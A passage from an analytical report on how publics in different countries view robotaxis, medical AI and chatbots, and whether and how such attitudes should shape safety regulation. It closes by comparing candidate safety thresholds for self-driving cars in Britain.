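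The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 16 countries in February and March 2026, and 35 percent said they used AI to manage their health. The figure was 59 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to Gulf Today (2026). Among users, 76 percent explored possible causes of their symptoms with AI, and 68 percent turned to it when they could not reach a health professional. High use may therefore reflect a shortage of doctors as much as a willingness to accept risk.

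### Chatbots and AI in general

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are using medical AI outside the hospital, and many also use it for company. Edelman found that 67 percent of those who use AI for their health talk to it about personal problems and emotions. That is about 23 percent of everyone surveyed. Edelman did not ask whether they knew the risks. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who get health information from chatbots were more likely to call it convenient than accurate. This suggests that some people accept doubtful answers to save time. That is a kind of risk acceptance, though nobody has told them how often the answers are wrong.

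Most international polls ask about AI in general, which one person may picture as a chatbot and another as a facial recognition camera. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most careful example, a Pew survey of 25 countries, not including China, in the first half of 2025. Interviewers reached most people by phone or face to face, and asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, as were 48 percent of Brazilians, compared with 19 percent of Indians and 16 percent of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited.

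The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran a larger survey, entirely online, of 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) reanalyses the data and describes the main pattern as an "emerging-economy premium", meaning that people in many poorer countries use AI more and view it more favourably than people in rich ones.

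### Whether caution carries over

The table compares attitudes to robotaxis, medical AI and chatbots in seven countries. If each country had a general level of caution about technology, the countries most nervous about robotaxis would also be the most nervous about the other two. The figures for medicine are for whole continents, and the last column is a proxy for attitudes to chatbots.

| Country | Self-driving cars | AI in medicine: positive view, by continent (Busch and colleagues) | AI in daily life: mainly concerned (Poushter and colleagues) |
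|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 73% uneasy in YouGov's survey; 34% trust AI in cars in XPENG's | Europe, 55% | 39% |
| Spain | 63% trust AI in cars in XPENG's survey | Europe, 55% | 39% |
| Sweden | 32% trust AI in cars in XPENG's survey | Europe, 55% | 31% |
| United States | 75% scared of automated driving in Continental's 2020 study | North America, 63% | 50% |
| Brazil | 45% would ride in a driverless taxi in BCG's survey | South America, 53% | 48% |
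| Japan | Most welcome the technology in Continental's 2020 study | Asia, 62% | 28% |
| China | 70% would get in, in XPENG's survey; 61% would ride in a driverless taxi in BCG's | Asia, 62% | Not surveyed |

A country's general concern about AI does not reliably predict whether its people will accept a particular AI product. Britons and Spaniards are equally concerned about AI in daily life but nearly 30 points apart on AI in cars. Swedes are less concerned about AI than the median public and unusually excited about it, yet they trust it in cars even less than Britons do. Brazilians are among the most worried about AI in general, but they were far more willing to take a driverless taxi than people in the reluctant markets. Acceptance also differs between products within a country. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, although most would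 never feel comfortable in a driverless taxi.

Japan and China fit the idea of a general attitude better. But each column comes from different people answering different questions, so some of the mismatches may be artefacts of the surveys. The best test would ask the same people, in the same countries, about all three products.

Acceptance may depend more on whether a person stays in charge than on the type of product. Biały and colleagues found that people tend to support AI that adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist AI that replaces human judgment. Both large surveys fit this pattern. Europeans are far more comfortable with driver aids than with self-driving cars, and patients want AI to be used with a doctor making the decision. A robotaxi has no driver to stay in charge. Chatbot users probably feel in charge because they can ignore the answer, which could explain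 why so many people who worry about AI still use chatbots.

*Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, by Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, compares how 323 Arabs in the Gulf states and 316 Britons responded in late 2023 to four scenarios that combined low or high AI autonomy with low or high stakes. In both groups, people who saw more risk in a scenario had more ethical concerns about it, and expected benefits softened those concerns when the stakes were high. Differences between the two cultures were modest. This is striking given how much AI use differs between the two places, but all participants were between 18 and 60 and already had some familiarity with AI, which alone would make the groups more alike.

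### Explanations for the differences

People in poor countries may have more to gain from a cheap substitute for a doctor or a lawyer, which is consistent with the emerging-economy premium. But in the Pew survey, income was a poor guide to how concerned a country was. South Korea, Israel and Japan are rich and relatively unconcerned, while Brazil is much poorer and about as worried as Australia. Income was closely related to awareness, with a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI.

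Kiss and Rosa-García propose that a country's political system influences how readily its people accept AI. They compared each country's average answers in the KPMG–Melbourne survey with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index and found that people in less democratic countries accept and trust AI more. They suggest that citizens who are used to opaque decisions from officials may demand less explanation from a machine.

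They then controlled for differences between countries in the share of women, average age, education, income per person, and three measures of AI literacy, covering people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it, and whether they had any training. With these controls, the link between democracy and acceptance of AI shrank by about two thirds but remained statistically significant. The link between democracy and trust in AI shrank by three quarters and could have been due to chance. After these adjustments, a country five points higher on the democracy scale, roughly the difference between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale.

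The finding held when Kiss and Rosa-García dropped China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. But their fullest model has 11 predictors for 47 countries, which leaves little data to separate one influence from another. They also warn that the results are correlations. People under authoritarian governments may be reluctant to criticize a technology that the state promotes, even in an online questionnaire.

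Democracy alone accounts for about half of the variation between countries in acceptance, and adding AI literacy raises this to 88 percent. But respondents rated both their own AI skill and their trust in the same questionnaire. If people in some countries tend to give high ratings on every question, both ratings will rise together, and the model will attribute to literacy a difference that comes from how people answer questionnaires. People who like AI may also learn to use it, in which case liking AI explains their literacy.

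Kiss and Rosa-García did not control for trust in government, which is another plausible explanation. People who expect officials to catch dangerous products have less reason to fear them. Poushter and colleagues found that 89 percent of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and few were mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, only 22 percent trusted their country to do so, and 47 percent were mainly concerned. People who are more enthusiastic about AI also tend to trust their government more to regulate it, but this could be because enthusiasm makes them less demanding of regulators. Trust also varies within countries and may depend on who is in power. In a US survey taken two months after a Republican president took office, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic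 leaners.

Trust in companies may matter as much for robotaxis. XPENG found that 94 percent of its Chinese respondents had at least some confidence that large technology and mobility companies act in consumers' interests, compared with 54 percent of its European respondents.

Carmakers prefer to explain the gap between countries by experience, since this implies resistance will fade once people ride in driverless cars. In XPENG's survey, 78 percent of Chinese respondents said they often used "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the world through machines such as cars, which may have made them more relaxed. But Continental's 2020 study found much the same divide between China and the West before driverless taxis were common anywhere, so riding in them cannot have created it. Experience may have widened the gap, but none of these surveys used the same question before and after a service opened.

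Culture is the weakest explanation. The psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance, which is how far people feel threatened by ambiguous situations. Driverless cars are new and their failures are hard to predict, so people in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance should like them least. But Hofstede scored Britain and Sweden low and Spain high, while XPENG's figures show more trust in AI in cars in Spain than in Britain or Sweden. South Korea also scores high, and its people are the least concerned about AI in Pew's survey. In a 20-country survey that included Hofstede's dimensions, S. Wang (2025) found that age, sex and education explained most of the variation in how people saw AI (reported in Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, 2025).

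Brauner and colleagues compared how people in Germany and China combine risk and benefit into an overall judgment of AI. In their survey, 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people each rated 15 of 71 possible AI developments. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but statistically their overall judgments still depended about equally on risk (−0.46) and benefit (+0.48). The Germans' judgments depended about twice as much on benefit (+0.72) as on risk (−0.34).

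If this holds more widely, Chinese enthusiasm comes from seeing more good in AI or less danger, not from a greater willingness to accept the dangers people see. The difference matters a lot to regulators, because people who see little danger have more reason to turn against a product after one bad accident than people who already knew the danger and accepted it. However, the samples are tiny, and Brauner and colleagues chose the two countries because they had convenient access to participants there.

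### Why the scores may not compare

People in different countries use rating scales differently. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 29 percent of African patients answered "extremely negative" or "extremely positive" about AI in medicine, compared with 14 percent of Europeans. African patients seem more positive than Europeans if one counts only "extremely positive" answers (20 percent against 13), but less positive if one also counts "rather positive" (51 percent against 55). This may partly reflect real disagreement among African patients and partly a custom of answering firmly. Roughly 85 to 94 percent of XPENG's Chinese respondents expressed trust in AI in each sector it asked about, which could reflect broad trust or a habit of agreeing.

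Researchers can correct for this by having everyone also rate the same imaginary case, such as a taxi with a stated crash record. If people in one country call that taxi "very safe" and people in another call it "fairly safe", the researchers can adjust each country's other answers accordingly.

Missing answers distort the rankings too. About a quarter of Indians in Pew's survey chose none of the three options on concern and excitement. Among those who chose one, 26 percent were mainly concerned, compared with the published 19 percent. Nearly all South Korean respondents chose one, so South Korea's lead as the least concerned country is larger than it looks.

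How pollsters recruit people probably matters more than either problem. When Pew interviewed people in person, fewer than half of Indians and Kenyans had heard even a little about AI. An online panel like the one in the KPMG–Melbourne survey can reach only people who use the internet, and Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more excited about AI than others. This bias is small in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, but it could be large in poorer ones, which would inflate the emerging-economy premium. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, people in India, Kenya and Nigeria were less concerned than those in the median country but hardly more excited. Between 16 and 20 percent were mainly excited, compared with a median of 16 percent. The premium may therefore be partly real and partly a result of using online panels.

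Samples can differ even when researchers use the same method everywhere. In Busch and colleagues' study, the African patients had a median age of 32 and 55 percent had a degree, compared with 55 years and 36 percent for the European patients. Differences between the places where they collected answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The study covered 74 hospitals in 43 countries, fewer than two per country on average, so it is hard to distinguish a national attitude from the attitude of patients at one clinic.

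Translation adds another uncertainty. Busch and colleagues offered their questionnaire in 26 languages but piloted it on 100 patients in a single Berlin radiology department. A question's meaning may change between German and Vietnamese, especially if it uses words such as "trust" or "comfortable." Meaning can also change within a language, as when English-speaking journalists reported "trust AI in cars" as "travel in an autonomous car."

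The most serious gap is that almost none of these surveys told people how safe the product was. A Spaniard and a Swede who give different answers about AI in cars may be assuming different levels of safety. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving 3,000 American adults scenarios that varied how well a medical AI performed, whether the FDA had approved it and whether a clinician was present. Better performance, FDA approval and a clinician's presence each made people more likely to choose the AI. Using the same scenarios in ten countries would show whether people in some places demand better performance or just assume that the AI performs worse.

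In surveys about self-driving cars, Peng Liu and colleagues showed people in Tianjin and South Korea the same death rates. Both groups wanted a similar improvement on human drivers, but the Tianjin respondents would accept only about a fifth of the death rate from human drivers that the Koreans would, and they were also stricter about self-driving cars. Theirs was the only Chinese sample shown actual death rates. Chinese city dwellers are the most eager of any public in these polls to ride in a self-driving car, but the polls that found this did not ask what death rate they would accept, so their enthusiasm does not show that they would accept a lower safety standard.

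## Whether regulators follow public attitudes, and whether they should

A difference in attitudes between two groups of the public affects a safety standard only if it influences someone who can write the standard, enforce it or force a change in it. This can happen in several ways, each of which gives weight to a different group of people. For example, someone who never answers a government consultation may still sit on a jury, and a cyclist who will never buy a robotaxi ride can still vote.

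### Routes from attitude to rule

Of the ways public opinion can influence policy, political theorists have studied elections the longest. Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* opens with Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament should listen to their advice but need not obey it. Burke seldom visited, neglected the city's merchants, and by 1780 had no chance of winning again. Politicians can now learn what voters think from polls, and they risk their careers if they ignore it. But each voter has only one vote to cover all of a candidate's views, so an opinion about AI affects the result only if the voter cares a great deal about it and the candidates disagree.

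Formal consultation lets people comment on a single rule, but few do. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Commission's 2020 public consultation, held before it drafted the Act. The online survey drew 406 replies from citizens, about a third of the total, and a later request for feedback drew seven. The questions were also leading, because they asked whether respondents agreed with the Commission's way of identifying high-risk AI and offered no alternative. Even so, only 39 percent of the citizens wanted compulsory requirements for high-risk AI alone, compared with 55 percent of the businesses. The Act broadly follows the approach the businesses preferred. The Commission could fairly object that the citizens who replied were volunteers and don't represent the European public, but the businesses were volunteers too.

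In some American courts, ordinary people's expectations can be the legal standard. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a California jury may find a product's design defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. In 1994 the state's supreme court limited that test to cases people can judge from everyday experience. For complicated designs, jurors weigh risks against benefits instead. Jurors might be able to decide without expert help how a robotaxi should behave as it approaches a stopped fire engine, but they would need experts to judge how its software combines radar and camera data.

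Buyers can push companies to change a product without any regulator. In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel notes that many companies had dropped BPA, a chemical used in plastics, while the FDA still allowed it in baby bottles. Robotaxi passengers can apply similar pressure by taking another taxi, but a cyclist in the next lane can't, because the cyclist isn't a customer.

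Journalists tell officials what alarms the public and tell the public what officials have done. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien report that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of where national policy is heading.

Officials may also act before anyone complains, to avoid blame. If a regulator approves a product that kills people, their families can appear on the news, but nobody knows who would have been saved by a product the regulator delayed. This favours strict rules, especially after a scandal. In Vogel's account, European officials adopted the precautionary principle after several failures that many people blamed on lax rules. The principle allows them to restrict a technology before they have conclusive evidence of harm. But fear of blame can also favour speed. *Most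 Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development out of concern that China would gain an advantage, and no president wants to be blamed for that.

### Demand for rules falls when rules arrive

Public demand also responds to policy, and the best-known account of how is the thermostat model. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from the level of policy the public prefers, P\*, and the level it actually has, P. The public's demand for more, R, is the difference:

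R = P\* − P

Suppose AI rules are scored from 0 to 10 for strictness, and the public wants 7 but the law provides 3. Demand for more regulation is then 4. If a new law raises the score to 6, demand falls to 1, although people are no more relaxed about AI. If a bad accident then raises the preferred level to 9, demand increases to 3. Pollsters who ask whether a government is doing too much or too little are measuring this gap between the preferred and actual levels.

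Wlezien tested the model on American public spending. Each year pollsters asked whether the government spent too much or too little on defense and on five social programs, and Wlezien compared the answers with what Congress had appropriated. When appropriations rose, fewer people wanted more spending. Soroka and Wlezien later extended the test to 19 spending areas in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that the public adjusted its demand as policy changed, and that politicians responded to that demand, though much more in some areas than in others.

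Safety rules are much harder to track than a budget, which is a published number that changes every year. The closest test to safety regulation is *Public Opinion and Dynamic Representation in the American States*, which compared environmental attitudes, water quality and state policy in the late 1980s and early 1990s and found a thermostatic pattern. Water pollution had been a political issue for decades by then.

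AI meets the model's conditions poorly. In Soroka (2017), the public's response depends on clear and accurate information about policy, which is harder to get when states and a national government share power. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a German survey, notes that awareness of AI regulation is itself uneven. According to Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, voters can guess which way policy is moving from who holds office when the parties take opposite sides on an issue, but not when the issue divides people along other lines. Most American Democrats and Republicans agree that AI is moving too fast, so voters probably learn little about AI policy from which party is in power.

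If people's demand for more regulation depends even weakly on how much they already have, comparisons between countries become harder. Europeans who think their government regulates AI about the right amount may want stricter rules than Americans who think theirs does too little, because the two groups start from different laws. If demand for more AI regulation fell in Europe as the AI Act took effect, that would not show that Europeans had come to accept more risk.

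### Precaution in Europe and the United States

Researchers argued about whether national attitudes explain national safety rules long before anyone regulated AI. Vogel claims that from about 1960 to 1990, American rules on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs were usually stricter than European ones, and that Europe has since been stricter on genetically modified crops, hormones in beef and toxic chemicals. Vogel gives three connected causes for the change: the European public became alarmed more often, European politicians of both left and right supported strict rules while American politicians split by party, and American procedures increasingly demanded a formal risk assessment before any new rule.

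This is weaker support than it looks for the claim that public attitudes shape safety standards. *Public Risk Perceptions and the Preferences of Policy Makers*, a chapter of Vogel's book, describes public concern growing substantially on both sides of the Atlantic in the late 1980s, just before the policies diverged. Any effect public alarm had on policy therefore depended on politicians who were willing to act on it.

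The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and his colleagues doubt that the change happened at all. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) compares how cautiously Europe and the United States regulated 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. They were equally cautious throughout on about a third of the risks. On another fifth, one side was stricter the whole time, Europe about as often as the United States. The rest shifted, slightly more often towards greater relative caution in Europe, but only 5 percent were the complete reversals that Vogel describes. Americans had become more cautious than Europeans about mad cow disease, fine-particle air pollution and smoking.

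Vogel and Wiener's group agree that they reached different answers mainly because they chose cases differently. Wiener's group is more convincing on the general pattern because Vogel studied prominent disputes. Such a sample will contain plenty of cases where alarm led to rules, and it omits disputes that never became famous. Robotaxis and chatbots are famous too, so a comparison limited to them will tend to overstate how much public attitudes matter.

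Wiener's group traces the differences to particular crises and the institutions that happened to handle them. Public opinion could still matter, but more as a reaction to events than as a settled national temperament. In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) tested five explanations, including risk perception, trade protection and legal systems, and found that none fully explained the pattern. Vogel and Wiener both reject the stereotype of bold Americans and timid Europeans.

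### Three countries that do not fit

British officials have not simply followed public attitudes on driverless cars. The British public was the wariest of the eight that YouGov polled in 2026, yet Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and in June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. It promoted the industry as a source of 38,000 jobs, although Britons say job losses are their biggest fear about these cars.

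One defence of the link between public attitudes and regulation is that wariness affected strictness rather than pace, since the Act measures self-driving cars against a careful and competent human driver, a higher bar than the average driver. Another is that few Britons care enough about driverless cars to change their vote. What Britons want for AI in general is clearer, but Britain still has no general AI law. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a September 2023 survey in which 60 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3 percent said it was doing too much.

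The United States has a similar gap. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Congress has several bills before it but has passed no binding safety law for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

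Part of the explanation is that neither party has much to gain or lose from the issue, because voters angry about AI have no obvious party to punish or reward. In the same survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Vogel's work on older risks suggests another reason. He thinks Americans may have put less pressure on the federal government when states wrote their own rules and companies changed products unprompted. California and New York now have frontier AI laws, which could have the same effect.

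People's answers to the polling question can also reflect concerns other than safety. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might well say that AI is developing too fast, but no test of a model's safety would reassure him. About half of Americans also call technological innovation a highly important goal for the government, so a member of Congress could cite the same survey to support either acting or waiting.

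China has the opposite combination. Its city dwellers are the most willing in any of these polls to ride in a driverless car, yet since 2022 its government has written detailed rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. One reason for the mismatch is that enthusiasm for driverless cars reveals little about attitudes to chatbots. The other is that, as Levy and Perl noted, Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with political discourse, and a government can want strict control of that whether or not the public is nervous about AI.

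These cases rule out the simple claim that the country with the more worried public has the stricter rules, but none of them shows that attitudes have no influence.

### How citizens rate the AI Act's categories

The AI Act provides a more detailed test, because it sorts AI systems by risk and researchers can ask citizens to do the same. Lima and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 48 systems, of which the Act prohibits 10, classifies 26 as high-risk and treats 12 as minimal-risk. The prohibited systems include police software that estimates from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, and the minimal-risk systems include one that summarizes books.

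The researchers analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each person saw four randomly selected systems and rated how much risk each posed to 13 things that EU law protects, such as health, equal treatment and democracy, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). They then chose whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or left alone.

Respondents barely distinguished between the EU AI Act's risk categories. They rated the prohibited systems as riskier than the minimal-risk ones, but by at most 0.67 points, on the item about personal liberty. For most of the 13 items, they saw no clear difference between prohibited and high-risk systems. Most respondents wanted regulation for systems in every category, and about one in four wanted to ban some of the systems that the Act prohibits. The Act therefore bans systems that most respondents would only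 regulate, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone when most would regulate them.

Lima and colleagues read this as possible support for minimum standards that apply to all AI, but the result is weaker evidence for that than it looks. "Regulated in some way" covers everything from a warning label to a licence, so it is an easy answer for anyone without a firm view. The descriptions were brief, so one respondent may have pictured an exam-grading AI as a helpful tool and another as a threat to students' futures. Unsure respondents may also have chosen the middle of the scale, which was labelled "moderate risk". On average, only about 118 people rated each system.

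Germans, French, Spaniards and Americans gave nearly the same answers about risk, bans and which requirements mattered. Yet Germany, France and Spain are covered by the EU's AI Act, while the United States has no national equivalent. If public attitudes decided the rules, the rules should be more alike. Existing European law explains the Act better. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval under European law, or if it appears on a list of sensitive uses. Legislators could have applied the first test without consulting public opinion.

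### Whether rules make people more accepting

Rules can also shape public attitudes. If people worry less about a product because they believe someone competent has checked it, strict rules could produce the acceptance that others then cite as a reason to loosen those rules.

Surveys of trust offer weak evidence that good regulation reassures people. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their own government to regulate it, but enthusiasts also trust foreign regulators more. In Brazil, 58 percent of those mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 30 percent of those mainly concerned. US regulators give Brazilians little protection, so this trust seems to reflect a general optimism about both the technology and the people in charge of it.

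Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In one by Bracic and colleagues, FDA approval made Americans more likely to choose a medical AI. This is direct evidence that a rule can raise acceptance, at least in hypothetical choices and for a regulator that people know. People also become more accepting of rules once they are in place. In *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, Boehm reports surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more, in which people reacted worse to policies such as car bans and vaccination mandates before they took effect than afterwards. Before a change, people focus on what they will personally lose. A government that drops a safety rule because of protests may therefore be reacting to opposition at its peak.

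Liking a product and wanting it regulated are also separate attitudes. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 about uses of AI including medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). People who expected more benefit were more supportive of using AI, but expected benefit did not drive their views on governing it. Officials who treat enthusiasm for AI products as support for lighter regulation are therefore probably making a mistake.

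### The case for ignoring public fear

Whether officials should follow public attitudes is a separate question from whether they do. The best-known case against comes from two American lawyers. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), and Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has developed similar arguments over several books. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

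1. Money and official attention are limited, so protecting people from one hazard leaves less for the others.
2. Public fear is a poor guide to how much harm a hazard does.
3. Safety rules should prevent as much harm as possible.
4. Officials who follow public fear therefore leave people to be hurt whom they could have protected.

One of Breyer's examples of waste is the cleanup of a toxic dump in New Hampshire. A company fought in court over the last stage, which would cost about $9.3 million. That stage would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating the soil.

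*Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* (Weber and Ancker, 2010) summarizes Sunstein's argument that nobody can be cautious about everything, because preventing one danger can increase another. Banning the insecticide DDT, for example, protects wildlife but may bring back malaria. Similarly, a city that bans robotaxis to avoid software errors still faces the risk of drunk and tired drivers.

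The claim that fear is a poor guide is more contested. Sunstein supports it by noting how easily vivid events come to mind. Canadians worried more about the respiratory disease SARS than about terrorism, and Americans the reverse, because SARS had struck Toronto and terrorists had struck New York. But Paul Slovic, whose surveys identified dread as the trait that matters most, argued in *Science* in 1987 that ordinary people judge risk by more than the number of deaths. Their estimates of yearly deaths are somewhat like the experts'. When researchers ask them about "risk", they also take dread and unfamiliarity into account.

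Slovic's reply explains some disagreements between the public and experts, but it doesn't apply well to AI. People can estimate deaths only from things whose death tolls are familiar. Lima and colleagues also collected near-identical ratings, which suggests that most people have little idea what different AI systems do.

### What the count leaves out

The deepest disagreement is over whether safety rules should aim only to prevent as much harm as possible. Slovic calls the public's idea of risk "much richer" than experts', because it includes things a death count leaves out, such as whether people agreed to the danger and whether those who bear it also benefit. The anthropologist Mary Douglas similarly thought that explaining the probabilities often fails to change minds because the calculation omits other things people care about.

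Slovic adds that counting deaths also involves value judgments. For example, American coal mining became safer over several decades if measured by deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous if measured by deaths per thousand miners. Both statistics are accurate, so a mining company and a miner's widow could each choose the one that suited them. Experts also bring their own attitudes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 425 computing master's students and the general public, and found that the students were more supportive than the public of using AI but not of regulating it.

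Sunstein argues that a democracy should respect its citizens' values without acting on their factual mistakes, and that a fear doesn't become a value just because someone calls it one. He also thinks that calling a risk "voluntary" is usually a rough way of describing how easily a person could have avoided it. Breyer proposed letting a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from politics, set priorities. Critics replied that nobody would trust such a group, but Breyer expected trust to come partly from doing the job well. Anyone who tried this with AI would start with low public trust, since 63 percent of Americans and 66 percent of Britons in 2023 thought regulators did not understand emerging technologies well enough, according to Dreksler and colleagues.

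Much of this dispute depends on why publics differ. Weber and Ancker conclude from earlier research that when groups take different amounts of risk, they usually disagree about how big the risk is and only rarely about how much risk is worth taking. If that holds for robotaxis, a wary public and a relaxed one cannot both be right about equally safe cars, and Sunstein's advice to correct the mistake makes sense. Dread complicates this conclusion, because the perceived risk in these studies already includes it, and dread is partly a judgment about which kinds of death are worse.

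### People who never agreed

Both positions are hardest to defend when people bear a risk they did not choose. Judging by Waymo's record, robotaxis injure far fewer cyclists and pedestrians than human drivers would, so an official who wanted to minimize injuries would allow them. A cyclist's objection that she never consented to robotaxis doesn't settle the matter, because she never consented to human drivers either, and keeping robotaxis out would expose her to more human drivers.

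Slovic's side has a better reply: people can consent as a community. Voters choose the legislators who decide who may hold a driving licence. In 2023, by contrast, a state commission allowed driverless taxis to charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco despite objections from city officials. The city has a fair complaint about who decides, and giving it a vote might address that complaint in a way that demanding a lower crash rate would not.

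Suppose a new fleet cuts a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, while deaths among cyclists rise from 5 to 10. An official who counts only the total would approve it. Cyclists would face more danger so that everyone else could be safer, and they would still object if they knew all the figures. Slovic has this kind of case in mind, and an official who dismissed the objection as irrational fear would be wrong.

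The two cases suggest that a regulator could reasonably follow public objections that would persist once people knew the facts, since these are judgments about values, over which experts have no special authority. Objections that would disappear call for better information. On this view, the public should have a large say in which harms count, how they may be shared out and who gets to decide, while the size of the risk is still settled by measurement. For example, a regulator could require that a new fleet leave no group of road users worse off, and ask engineers to show whether the fleet meets that requirement.

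Polls rarely show which kind of objection people have, since an answer like "too fast" could reflect either. The test also requires facts to give people, and for some products nobody has them. When a parent follows a chatbot's bad advice about a sick child, the child never agreed to the risk, and no agency can say how often this happens per thousand conversations. Experts therefore can't ask the public to trust the numbers over its fear in that case, because they have no numbers.

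## Setting a safety threshold for self-driving cars

Robotaxi companies know how many miles their cars have driven and how many crashes they have had, whereas nobody knows how often chatbots give harmful advice. This makes self-driving cars the easiest AI product to hold to a measured level of safety, though someone still has to choose that level. Britain has worked on that choice since 2018 through a law reform review, an Act of Parliament, several consultations and a set of public workshops, but its draft standard does not include a crash rate.

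### The candidates

The lowest safety threshold with serious support is the average human driver, but a self-driving car could meet it and still be more dangerous than most drivers. If nine drivers in ten crash once every million miles and the tenth, who drives drunk, crashes 11 times, the average is two crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.9 would beat that average but crash nearly twice as often as nine of the ten drivers. In real crash records, too, a minority of drivers have a disproportionate share of the crashes, so many of the Americans who told Nees that they drive more safely than average may have been right.

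The "competent and careful" driver comes from British criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving below that driver's standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. A magistrate can apply the test to one event, such as a car drifting across a lane, without statistics. A regulator who applied it to a whole fleet would need the crash rate of people who are sober, rested and watching the road, but police records don't separate their miles from everyone else's.

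A third possibility is to require self-driving cars to be several times as safe as human drivers, such as the four to five times that Liu and colleagues derived from their Tianjin survey. A multiple is easy to state, but it depends on a baseline human crash rate and a decision about which crashes to count.

The last candidate judges a risk by a person's chance of dying from it in a year, without a comparison to human drivers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work to workers and the public, set out this approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes it, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, meaning too small to need more work. Between those limits, a risk is tolerable only if whoever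 creates it has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

"Reasonably practicable" means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a company plans to build 100,000 cars, and an extra sensor costs £500 per car, or £50 million in total. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. If the sensor would save ten lives, it would cost £5 million per life, and an inspector would probably insist on it. If it would save only one, the company could reasonably refuse. A car ten times safer than a human driver could still fail this test if its maker had left out a cheap improvement.

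The table shows how much the candidate thresholds differ. The figures are based on about 1,600 road deaths a year among some 67 million people in Great Britain, and on the assumption that every vehicle just meets the given threshold while people travel as much as they do now.

| Threshold | Chance of dying in a year | Road deaths a year in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | about 6,700 |
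| Average driver (today's roads) | 1 in 42,000 | about 1,600 |
| Careful and competent driver | no agreed figure | fewer than 1,600 |
| Four to five times as safe as today | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 210,000 | 320 to 400 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 67 |

HSE's limit would allow four times as many road deaths as Britain has now, though the comparison is rough because HSE looks at the people most exposed to a hazard and the table at the average person. The pressure to make roads safer therefore comes entirely from the duty to keep reducing risk, not from the numerical limit. That duty fits what many people seem to want from a new technology, but it gives engineers no target, and judging whether a car meets it requires examining what else its maker could have done.

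### From the Law Commissions to the 2024 Act

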